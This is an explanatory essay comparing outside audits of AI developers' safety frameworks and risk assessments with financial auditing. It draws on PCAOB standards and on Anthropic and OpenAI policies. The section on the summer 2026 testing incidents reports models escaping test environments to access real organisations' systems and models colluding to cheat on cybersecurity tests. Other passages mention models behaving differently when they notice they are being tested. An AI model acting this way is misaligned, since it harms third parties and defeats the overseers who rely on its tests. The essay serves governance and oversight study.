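# Independent verification of AI developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments, compared with financial auditing

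## Safety frameworks, risk assessments and the demand for outside checks

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The laws that single out frontier developers define them by their revenue and the computing power they use for training. These companies publish two kinds of document about severe risks. A safety framework is a plan that specifies which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, what it does when a model has them, and who decides. A risk assessment gives the company's reasoned judgement, for a given model or period, of how likely severe harm is and whether its safeguards are sufficient.

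Independent verification means that someone outside the company checks whether it follows its safety framework and whether its risk assessments are sound. Financial audits have long given investors something similar for company accounts, but there is much less of it for AI safety. Developers test their models, sometimes with hired outside help, and publish reports on the results, but Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, observed that consumers, businesses and governments have to take those reports on trust.

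### Inside a safety framework

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from September 2023 and reached version 3.4 in July 2026. It is built around four capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Two of them concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would need to make a new kind. The third threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage. The fourth covers automated research, which for now means research on AI itself.

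That last threshold shows how hard such thresholds are to define. Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress has doubled in speed, to two years' progress in one, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. If computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (nine times nine) in a doubled year, not 18-fold. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026 and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

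Anthropic asks for "a strong argument" that the danger is contained, rather than setting a list of tests with pass marks. It says it cannot yet specify which evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also accepts that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ a lot from another's.

The safeguards are more concrete, at least for the dangers that Anthropic thinks already exist. For the lower weapons threshold, it promises to maintain or improve its current protections, which include classifiers that automatically filter dangerous exchanges, controlled exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. For more advanced capabilities, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and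 it does not commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures alone. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company at first committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic replaced that approach in its February 2026 rewrite, arguing that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace.

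Decisions on release stay inside the company. Staff experts draft the risk assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether it is adequate and whether to proceed with the model. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a say in who sits on the board. The board and the Trust must give explicit approval only when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models pose anyway.

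OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. At High, safeguards must be in place before release, and at Critical they must also cover development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, and management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI had to use the Critical level in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. One way for a model to reach that level is to plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that fell short of its new security requirements and put monitors on every use of the model as an agent. It announced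 its conclusion a day after reaching it but published no test scores with the announcement.

Frameworks also change often. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The changelog lists nine versions, five of which took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anyone checking a year of the company's conduct would first have to work out which version applied on which day.

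### What a risk assessment contains

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing its abilities, test results and safeguards. Anthropic has also committed to publishing a broader Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. In each report, the company must describe how models might cause catastrophe, the evidence on each model, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. It must also explain why the benefits justify that risk and disclose any notable departures from the practices described in the previous report.

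Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is 186 pages long, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The report's section on misalignment (models acting on goals that their makers did not intend) makes eight numbered claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. Another is that severe, pervasive and so far unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". A later claim is that Anthropic has thought of enough of the possible threats.

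The "very unlikely" claim is an example of the reasoning an auditor would face. Anthropic supports it with four arguments: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, a review of how it trained the current models, and direct assessment of their behaviour. It rates each argument as showing only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to reach "very unlikely" is fair if they would not all fail for the same reason. But Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may notice more often than it believes that they are being tested. If so, their good behaviour under assessment would count for less, and the good record of earlier models might too, though reasonable people could disagree about how much less.

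Other statements in such a report are factual, and these can also be wrong. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlighted a disclosure in the August document that bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months. Anthropic downgraded the verdict of its February report as a result. It deserves credit for publishing this, but a reader of the February report had no obvious way to discover the gap, because the records that revealed it belonged to Anthropic.

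### Why readers cannot check for themselves

Most of the evidence is private. Anthropic may redact parts of a Risk Report to comply with the law, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to keep dangerous information from spreading. These are decent reasons, and the company promises to disclose that each redaction exists. But the complete text goes only to a group of at least 200 employees, not to the public.

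Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers who see nearly everything. Such a review is compulsory when a report both covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has redactions important enough to prevent a reader from judging the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the first condition holds, and its officers, board or Trust decide whether the second does. The Trust can also ask for a review at other times.

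METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what access to unpublished information can add to an outside review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, saw a private version of the August report and a good deal of other unpublished data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A member of the public would have struggled to reach that second judgement.

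AI developers also "kind of write their own rules," Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told Kahn. In 2024, for example, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of its policy extended the interval to six months, according to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The delay was trivial, and Anthropic reported it voluntarily. The longer interval may have produced better tests, but a listed company that files its accounts late cannot respond by lengthening the reporting period.

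Developers also have a lot to gain from a reassuring report. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The source is not neutral, because its publisher, the Center for AI Safety, led a public statement against the company, but the sum is not in dispute. A finding that Anthropic's newest models pose serious risks could drive away customers and investors or delay a release.

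None of this shows that developers slant their reports, and there is some evidence against it. OpenAI's announcement about Astra was poor advertising for the company. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had halted the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. But outsiders cannot always tell a candid report from a slanted one, and a careful company has no good way to prove that it is careful.

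### The testing incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identified the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) noted that Meta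 had also disclosed a case in which testing reached beyond the test environment.

OpenAI staff took weeks to notice that a group of models had begun cooperating to cheat on cybersecurity tests, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026).

Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its first count was incomplete because its search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while assembling material to share with METR, and found a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude, the company's own model, reviewed them and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

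This episode supports outside review, even though no outsider caught the mistake, because preparing a file for somebody else exposed a gap in the company's hurried search. There is also some doubt about the final figure of four, because Anthropic chose which records to search and a Claude model did much of the searching for misconduct by other Claude models.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to the models, which had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and been willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic planned an independent review with METR. It had already raised one of its risk levels from "very low" to "low" in its August Risk Report, citing the incidents, SC Media reported.

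On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Three days later, six companies signed a White House accord that includes a promise of outside checks. Mascellino linked the accord's wording on models that hack into systems to that summer's disclosures.

### What an audit is, and who is asking for one

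People who want outside checks do not all want the same thing, and the terms they use make this hard to see. An evaluation tests a model. In an inspection, authorised people examine a site, a system or a set of records, often for a government, and may report only to that government. A certifier vouches that a product or organisation meets a published standard, usually for a fixed period. An audit is an independent, evidence-based examination of somebody's claims against stated criteria, and it ends in a report to others. Evaluations can supply some of that evidence, but a good test result does not show whether the company ran every test it had promised or left out the ones that went badly.

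An audit therefore involves three parties. The first makes claims and is responsible for them, as a company's management is for its accounts and a developer is for its risk assessment. The second, the auditor, checks those claims. The third relies on the auditor's findings because it cannot check the claims itself. In finance, the third party is mainly shareholders and lenders, who chose to put money into the company. In AI, it includes customers, governments, and people who have never used the product but would suffer if it helped someone start an epidemic. If a developer hires an expert and keeps the findings to itself, no third party can rely on them, and the work is closer to consulting.

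Brundage, whose new institute AVERI promotes AI auditing, wants rigorous external audits to a common standard, and told Kahn that business customers, insurers and investors may also come to demand them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, would have government bodies verify what companies disclose under California's law. The companies behind the White House accord agreed to have an external "auditor or evaluator" assess whether their internal controls work, a phrase that could mean either of two different jobs. Anthropic's policy calls for a third-party review about once a year of whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. The review does not cover substantive outcomes, so a developer could pass with a perfect record after releasing a model whose safeguards were too weak.

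## How an audit of financial statements reaches an opinion

An auditor of company accounts has to give an opinion on whether the accounts are right, or close enough not to mislead the people who rely on them. Anthropic's yearly compliance review, by contrast, covers only procedure. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies and sets their rules. Many other countries use international standards with much the same structure.

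The PCAOB's audit risk standard, *AS 1101*, requires the auditor to obtain reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence, that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. A misstatement is a figure or disclosure that is wrong or missing, and it is material if it could change a reader's decision. Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts that contain a material misstatement. Eliminating this risk would be too expensive, so the auditor has to decide how much is acceptable and choose tests to match.

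### Planning the audit

An audit firm first decides whether to accept the company as a client. It considers whether the managers seem honest, whether its own staff know the industry, and whether it has any tie to the company that would compromise its independence. Large audits often involve several firms. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2101*, the lead auditor must get a written statement from each other firm on whether it has procedures for complying with the independence rules.

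The auditor then studies how the business makes money, what has changed since last year, how complicated its operations are, and where somebody might have a reason to cheat. If a company is short of cash and its industry is shrinking, its managers are under pressure to make the figures look better than they are, so the auditor should check them more closely.

The auditor next determines what is material. Under the legal test, which comes from the 1976 US Supreme Court case *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the "total mix" of information. That definition is too imprecise to plan tests around, so the PCAOB's *Consideration of Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (now AS 2105) also requires the auditor to set a specific dollar amount. For a company that earns $100 million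 a year, the auditor might choose $5 million.

The limit for any single account has to be lower, perhaps $3 million, because several errors too small to matter separately can matter together. Auditors call this limit tolerable misstatement. They may also set a stricter limit for sensitive items, such as deals between the company and its directors.

Audit reports in the US do not disclose the materiality figure, so an investor learns that the accounts are right "in all material respects" but not how large an error the auditor was prepared to overlook. Researchers also knew little about the amounts that auditors choose until *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments* drew on documents that the eight largest firms had submitted to the PCAOB. According to the paper, most earlier work had to infer the amounts from errors that companies later corrected.

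### The claims behind a figure

Each figure in the accounts contains several claims. Suppose a furniture maker reports that its customers owe it $20 million. Auditors call the claims behind that figure assertions, and the PCAOB's *AS 1105* has five categories of them:

- **Existence:** the customers are real and do owe the money.
- **Completeness:** the figure leaves out no debts.
- **Valuation:** the company can expect to collect about $20 million, after allowing for customers who will not pay.
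- **Rights:** the debts still belong to the furniture maker, which has not sold them to a bank.
- **Presentation:** the accounts classify and describe the debts properly, for instance by showing loans to directors separately from ordinary sales.

A good test of one assertion can be useless for another. To check existence, the auditor can ask the customers on the company's list of debts to confirm what they owe. This test cannot reveal a debt that the company left off the list, no matter how many customers reply. To find one, the auditor has to start from another source, such as the shipping records, and check whether the company recorded a sale for the shipments listed there.

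The same problem arises with AI safety claims. An auditor who sampled only the exchanges that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had screened would have missed the contractor exchanges for which the classifiers were switched off.

### Testing the company's own controls

Internal controls are a company's procedures for preventing and catching errors and breaches. At the furniture maker, one might require a manager to approve a customer's credit before the goods leave the warehouse. If the controls work well, the auditor can do less checking of individual sales. But the auditor needs evidence that employees follow the procedures, and under PCAOB rules, asking them is not enough.

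The auditor might pick shipments from across the year and look for the manager's approval on each. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on sampling, gives an example in which the auditor can tolerate a failure rate of 5%, tests 60 items and finds no failures. The auditor may then conclude that the control works well enough, because if the true failure rate were 5%, each item would have a 95% chance of passing, and all 60 would pass only about 4.6% of the time (0.95 to the power of 60).

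If two of the 60 fail, the auditor may have to conclude the opposite. Two in 60 is only 3.3%, but even if the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain two failures or fewer about 42% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that the true rate is below 5%.

A missing approval does not prove that a sale was false, because the manager may have forgotten to sign for a good customer. Some controls leave no paperwork, so auditors cannot test them by sampling and have to watch people at work instead. The PCAOB accepts that people may behave differently when an auditor is watching. Anthropic has much the same worry about models that notice they are being tested.

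### How much testing is enough

The state of the controls helps determine how much more the auditor has to test. The usual reasoning follows a short formula, the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that an assertion would be materially wrong if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the controls would fail to prevent or catch the error in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests would miss it. The first two depend on the company, so the auditor can only assess them, but the auditor can reduce detection risk by testing more items or using better tests.

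Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of 5%. To be cautious, the auditor assumes that the inherent risk is 100%, and judges that the controls would stop a material error about half the time, which makes control risk 50%. Then:

detection risk = 5% ÷ (100% × 50%) = 10%

The auditor's tests can therefore have at most a 10% chance of missing a material error.

In a hypothetical set of 100 accounts like this one, all would be materially wrong without controls. The controls correct 50. The auditor catches 45 of the 50 that are still wrong and misses five, which is 5% of the original 100. The auditor then approves 55 accounts, the 50 correct ones and the five with missed errors, so about 9% of approved accounts are wrong. The 9% figure is the relevant one for a reader who sees only approved accounts.

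The PCAOB splits detection risk into two parts. One is the chance that broader checks, such as comparing the year's sales with the factory's output, miss the error. The other is the chance that a sample of individual items misses it. The table below uses the PCAOB's risk figures for a 5% target and 100% inherent risk. The last column gives the sample size needed in a simple case where the auditor expects no errors and wants to catch an error rate of 5%.

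| Control risk | Chance that broader checks miss the error | Chance that the sample may miss it | Items to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 59 |
| 50% | 100% | 10% | 45 |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 32 |
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 14 |

Good controls cut the sample from 59 items to 14. Real samples are often larger because auditors usually expect a few errors. Auditors may also give more weight to expensive items. Unless the population is very small, its size makes almost no difference, so a random sample of 45 invoices is about as informative for a population of a million as for one of ten thousand.

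The formula is less exact than it looks because its inputs are judgements. One auditor might put control risk at 50% and another at 70%. The PCAOB describes the model as an aid to planning that leaves out some of what matters. The model also treats the risks as independent, which they may not be. If a chief executive orders staff to ignore the controls and forges papers for the auditor, both the controls and the auditor's tests can fail together, and multiplying the risks then understates the overall audit risk. The calculation of the sample size also assumes that the auditor will recognise an error on seeing it, so testing more invoices does not help if the auditor cannot tell that they are false.

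### Testing transactions and balances

After setting a target for detection risk, the auditor tests the figures themselves. These tests can include inspecting contracts, counting stock, redoing calculations, and writing to banks and customers. The auditor examines large or suspicious items individually and samples from the rest. If software can run a check on every transaction, the auditor may not need a sample.

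The auditor then has to project the errors found in a sample onto the whole population. In one of the PCAOB's examples, an auditor tests 50 items out of 1,000 and finds that the company has overstated them by $3,000 in total. The sample is one twentieth of the population, so the projected error is $60,000. If the tolerable error were $50,000, correcting the $3,000 would not be enough. If the projection were $10,000, the auditor could be fairly confident that the true error was tolerable. A projection just under $50,000 would still be a problem, because the true error could easily be more than $50,000.

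Projecting a sample's error rate onto the whole population works only if every item had a chance of selection. An auditor who picks out the ten strangest of 1,000 invoices may learn a lot from them but cannot project their error rate onto the other 990. The auditor also has to ask why an error happened. A clerk who misread an instruction may produce the same wrong figure as a manager who invented a customer, but the invented customer casts doubt on everything else the manager has supplied.

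### Forming the opinion

At the end, the auditor adds up the errors that the company has not corrected and judges whether they are material, considering more than their size. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810 ARM Amendment*, a small illegal payment can be material if it could lead to a large liability or loss of revenue. A small intentional misstatement can also be material.

The auditor then gives one of four opinions. In an unqualified, or clean, opinion, the auditor states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's finances under the relevant accounting rules. The PCAOB's *AS 3101* sets most of this opinion's wording, and *AS 3105* covers the other three opinions.

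A qualified opinion states that the accounts are fair *except for* a particular problem. For example, if a company left some of its leases out of its debts, the auditor would explain the omission and, if possible, how much it changed the figures. PCAOB rules forbid phrases such as "subject to" because they are not clear or forceful enough. If the problems are so serious that the accounts as a whole are not fair, the auditor gives an adverse opinion.

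The fourth possibility is a disclaimer, in which the auditor declines to give an opinion, often because the evidence was not available. If the company itself has significantly restricted what the auditor can examine, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim. A similar rule would be valuable in AI, because a developer that kept its auditor away from important test records would get no opinion instead of a favourable one with a caveat.

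Larger listed companies in the US get a separate opinion on their internal controls over financial reporting. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the auditor looks for material weaknesses, which are flaws that leave a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected. One material weakness is enough for the auditor to judge the controls ineffective, even if the accounts are right, since a company with poor controls may have avoided misstatements by chance that year. The auditor starts with controls that affect the whole company, including the attitude of senior managers and the board's oversight of them, and works down to particular accounts.

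Readers of a clean opinion used to learn very little about how hard it had been to reach. Since a 2017 reform, auditors of most listed companies must also describe any critical audit matters. These are material issues that the auditor discussed, or should have discussed, with the board's audit committee and that required especially difficult, subjective or complex judgement. The auditor must explain why each was difficult and how the audit team dealt with it. The PCAOB expects most audits to have at least one. It exempts some organisations from the requirement, including brokers and the newer listed companies that US law classes as "emerging growth". A critical audit matter does not weaken the opinion, and an auditor may not report one in place of a qualification.

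### Estimates, survival and forecasts

Much of this concerns things that have already happened, such as whether the furniture left the warehouse. An AI developer's risk assessment is mostly a judgement about what could happen. Its closest equivalents in accounting are estimates, assessments of whether the company can stay in business, and forecasts. Auditors give less assurance about matters further in the future.

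Financial statements contain many estimates, such as how many of a bank's loans will go bad. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2501*, the auditor can test an estimate in three ways, separately or together. The first is to examine how the bank arrived at its figure, including its data, method and main assumptions. The second is to make an independent estimate and compare the two. The auditor's estimate may be a range, but the range must include only reasonable outcomes. The third is to look at what happened after the date the estimate applies to, such as which borrowers missed payments in the weeks before the auditor signed the report.

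The first two methods would carry over to AI risk assessments quite well. An auditor could examine a developer's reasoning or ask other experts to make their own assessment. The third would help with claims about ordinary misuse, where new cases appear constantly, but a few weeks without an incident provide almost no evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

When an estimate depends on what the company intends to do, the auditor considers whether the company has kept to its plans in the past, what its budgets and minutes show, what reasons it gives, and whether it has the money and the legal right to carry out the plan. The same checks would be a sensible way to examine a developer's promise to maintain a safeguard.

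Auditors also have to look for bias across all the estimates together, because each figure may be defensible on its own even when they all favour the company. Auditors can be biased too. *Audit Focus*, a publication for auditors from the regulator PCAOB, cautions that they may anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that supports it.

For some questions, conclusive evidence does not exist yet. A company facing a big lawsuit, for example, cannot know how the judge will rule. Under PCAOB standards, a clean opinion is still ordinarily appropriate if the evidence that is or should be available supports management's analysis of the lawsuit and the accounts describe it properly. But if management has thrown away relevant records or refuses to hand them over, the auditor should qualify or disclaim the opinion, because a company should not benefit from uncertainty it has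 created.

The PCAOB's *Consideration of an Entity's Ability to Continue as a Going Concern* also requires the auditor to evaluate whether there is substantial doubt that the company can stay in business, or remain a "going concern", for a reasonable period, at most one year from the date of the accounts. Repeated losses, unpaid loans or the loss of a major customer may raise such doubt. The auditor then examines management's plans for dealing with the problem, such as borrowing money or selling a factory, and how likely they are to work. If substantial doubt remains, the report must say so plainly, without conditional wording such as "if losses continue, there may be substantial doubt".

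The PCAOB states explicitly that the auditor does not have to predict the future. If a company collapses within a year of a report that expressed no doubt about its survival, that does not by itself show that the auditor did a bad job. Readers should not take the absence of such doubt as assurance that the company will survive, though many probably do, since survival is one of the things they most want to know about.

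A company that wants an accountant's report on a forecast has to ask for it separately, because the annual audit does not normally cover forecasts. The PCAOB's *Financial Forecasts and Projections* provides for three kinds of work. In an examination, the accountant assesses the forecast and the support for it. In a compilation, the accountant helps prepare the forecast but gives no assurance. With agreed-upon procedures, the accountant carries out a list of checks and reports the results.

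The international standard-setter, IAASB (2021), has its own standard for examining forecasts, and *Engagements to examine and report on prospective financial information* (2023) reproduces a model report of that type. In it, the accountant gives limited assurance, the weaker kind, on the assumptions, stating that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that they are not a reasonable basis for the forecast. The accountant gives a positive opinion only on whether the company has properly prepared the forecast from those assumptions, and warns that actual results are likely to be different.

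An AI auditor who used this approach could confirm that a developer's conclusion follows from its premises, and could report finding no evidence that the premises are unreasonable. This would be useful, but it falls well short of an opinion that the AI model is safe.

### The expectation gap

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public thinks auditors promise and what they do promise. Auditors don't promise that a company with a clean opinion is honest, well run or safe to invest in, or that somebody has checked every transaction, though people may take the opinion to mean all of this. A badly managed company that reports its losses accurately can deserve a clean opinion.

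The gap causes the most trouble when a fraud comes to light. Auditors cannot disclaim responsibility for fraud, because reasonable assurance covers fraud as well as error. However, it covers only material misstatements, and the PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents. They must follow up signs that a document may be false, but a competent auditor may still accept a forgery that shows none.

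Auditors also sometimes do less than the rules require. In its statement *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported shortcomings in how auditors were meeting their responsibilities to detect fraud. It cautioned them against focusing on honest errors and overlooking signs of fraud. Teaching the public what an audit means would not narrow this part of the gap, though tougher inspections of audit firms might.

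AI audits could easily have the same problem. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit supports. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out materially significant deception by the company, which is more than any financial auditor promises. Brundage and colleagues accept that the two highest levels are not yet feasible. A customer told only that a developer has "passed an audit" may well assume it was at the highest level when it was at the lowest.

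## What can be verified: compliance, accuracy and adequacy

People who ask whether an AI developer could pass an audit may be asking about compliance, accuracy or adequacy. Compliance means that the company did what it promised in its safety framework. Accuracy means that the facts in its risk assessment are right and its conclusions follow from them. Adequacy means that the remaining risk would be acceptable if the company carried out its plan perfectly. The public probably cares most about adequacy, which is also the hardest to check.

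A developer can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, but said it thought the resulting risk was minimal. If so, the company had fallen short on compliance, though its report was accurate and its models were safe enough. Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report as its policy required, but later had to downgrade the report's verdict because of the contractor exchanges that its bioweapon classifiers had never screened.

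The questions of accuracy and adequacy overlap, since anyone judging adequacy has to start from the facts the developer reports. An expert who approves a set of safeguards without knowing that one of them is switched off has approved a different set from the one in use.

### An invented example: model M

Suppose a developer releases a model, M, and states that it is below the company's biological-weapons threshold and that its safeguards are sufficient. The framework sets the threshold at the point where a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make a known weapon. M correctly answered 122 of 200 questions about laboratory methods (61%), and the developer had decided beforehand that a score under 70% would put a model below the threshold. The developer also has a filter, which blocked 297 of 300 test attempts to get dangerous help (99%).

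An auditor could break this statement into assertions, much as the furniture maker's auditor did with the $20 million that customers owed.

| Assertion | What it means for M | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The developer ran the tests, and ran them on M | Document check: test logs and records of model versions |
| Completeness | The report covers every relevant test, including runs with worse results | Document check, starting from computing records |
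| Valuation of the score | M's true score is about 61% | Repeated test |
| Valuation of the danger | A score under 70% means M could not significantly help a novice | Expert judgement |
| Valuation of the filter | The filter blocks about 99% of attempts | Repeated test with new attempts |
| Rights | The developer controls the filter wherever M is available, including on other companies' cloud services | Document check, plus trial requests on each service |
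| Presentation | The summary goes no further than the results | Expert judgement |
| Adequacy | The remaining risk is acceptable | Expert judgement, plus a decision about how much risk is tolerable |

Rights fits least closely, and adequacy has no real counterpart in the financial list, because a clean audit opinion does not mean that a company is well run.

A developer could most easily mislead people about completeness. If it tested five versions of M and reported only the lowest score, every document behind that score would be genuine. The auditor would have to look for every run of the 200 questions, including any missing from the developer's own list of tests.

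Repeating the test with 200 new, equally difficult questions could easily give 57% or 65% by chance, so a small difference from the original 61% would not show that the developer had made a mistake. A bigger worry is that M might score 75% if the testers let it reason for longer or gave it several tries. The 61% would then be accurate for the test as the developer ran it, but misleading about what M can do.

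Repeating the test, however many times, would not show whether the 70% cutoff is meaningful. M might do badly on written questions and still be good at helping a novice work out why an experiment failed, or the reverse. Biologists could give informed opinions on this, but they might disagree.

Even if the filter does block 99% of attempts, the safeguards as a whole could be good or poor. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, somebody who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one past the filter (1 − 0.99^100). If the developer closes an account after five blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 5% per account, though a determined person may open more accounts. A single answer is also far from enough to build a weapon.

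Even if the experts agreed on the size of the remaining risk, someone would still have to decide whether it was acceptable, and biologists have no special authority to decide that for everyone else. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits found in aviation and nuclear power. M's auditor would have no agreed limit to compare the risk with.

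### Outside checks on tests and reasoning

In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, divided outside assessments into three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment. Outsiders can rerun tests, usually only those whose results are surprising, close to a threshold or important to safety. They can review the methods, for instance by checking whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge of microbes. They can also check the whole argument from results to conclusion for errors, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. For M, these three checks would cover the score, the meaning of the cutoff and the final claim that the safeguards suffice.

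In work on robustness, outsiders choose their own methods. They might design a new test of M's abilities or spend weeks trying to defeat its filter. This can reveal dangers that the developer never thought to test for, but if the testers find none, it may only be because they were not skilled or creative enough.

Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff that it lacks. It can make a risk assessment much better, but it hardly counts as an outside check, because the outsiders help produce the assessment. If they audited it afterwards, they would be reviewing their own work.

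The Forum acknowledges that reviewers who work from documents see how safeguards are supposed to work, which may differ from how they work in practice. It also says that exact replication may be impossible, because models can answer the same question differently or because the developer will not share its methods. But the Forum's members are the companies under assessment, and its report lets them decide when to use outside assessors and how thorough the assessment should be. The report does not cover regulatory compliance or wider auditing.

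### Weak frameworks and late amendments

A company can comply fully with its safety framework and still manage risk poorly if the framework is weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. All 12 scored under 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, which would let them comply without taking those steps.

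These scores depend on criteria that the scorers chose, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. They also measure whether a framework contains a commitment, and a company may do better or worse in practice. But a median of 18% would be hard to attribute to strict scoring alone.

A company can also change its framework shortly before a release. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after concluding that Astra might have reached the Critical level. Two weeks later, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI was preparing a broad release of Astra that would give only a limited group its full cyber capabilities. There were good reasons to revise the framework after the summer's incidents, and limiting access may have been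 sensible, but a company that can rewrite its rules while deciding on a release can make almost any decision compliant.

In May 2025, Anthropic made a small change to one of its security standards that made compliance easier without making any model more secure. The standard no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders, whereas it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that the dangers in question did not call for such protection.

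When a company has just amended its framework, an auditor should report whether the company's decision would have complied with the previous version as well as the current one. Similarly, a company that changes an accounting policy normally has to recalculate the previous year's figures so that readers can compare the two years. Anthropic already publishes a changelog and marked-up copies of most new versions of its framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that when a company does not explain its changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a reasonable adaptation from a weakening.

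### Terms that nobody can check

Whether M could "significantly help" a novice depends heavily on what "significantly" means. OpenAI had a public dispute over similar wording after it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. The company treated the model as High risk for cybersecurity but acknowledged in its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that a High rating also required safeguards against the model deceiving its makers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them.

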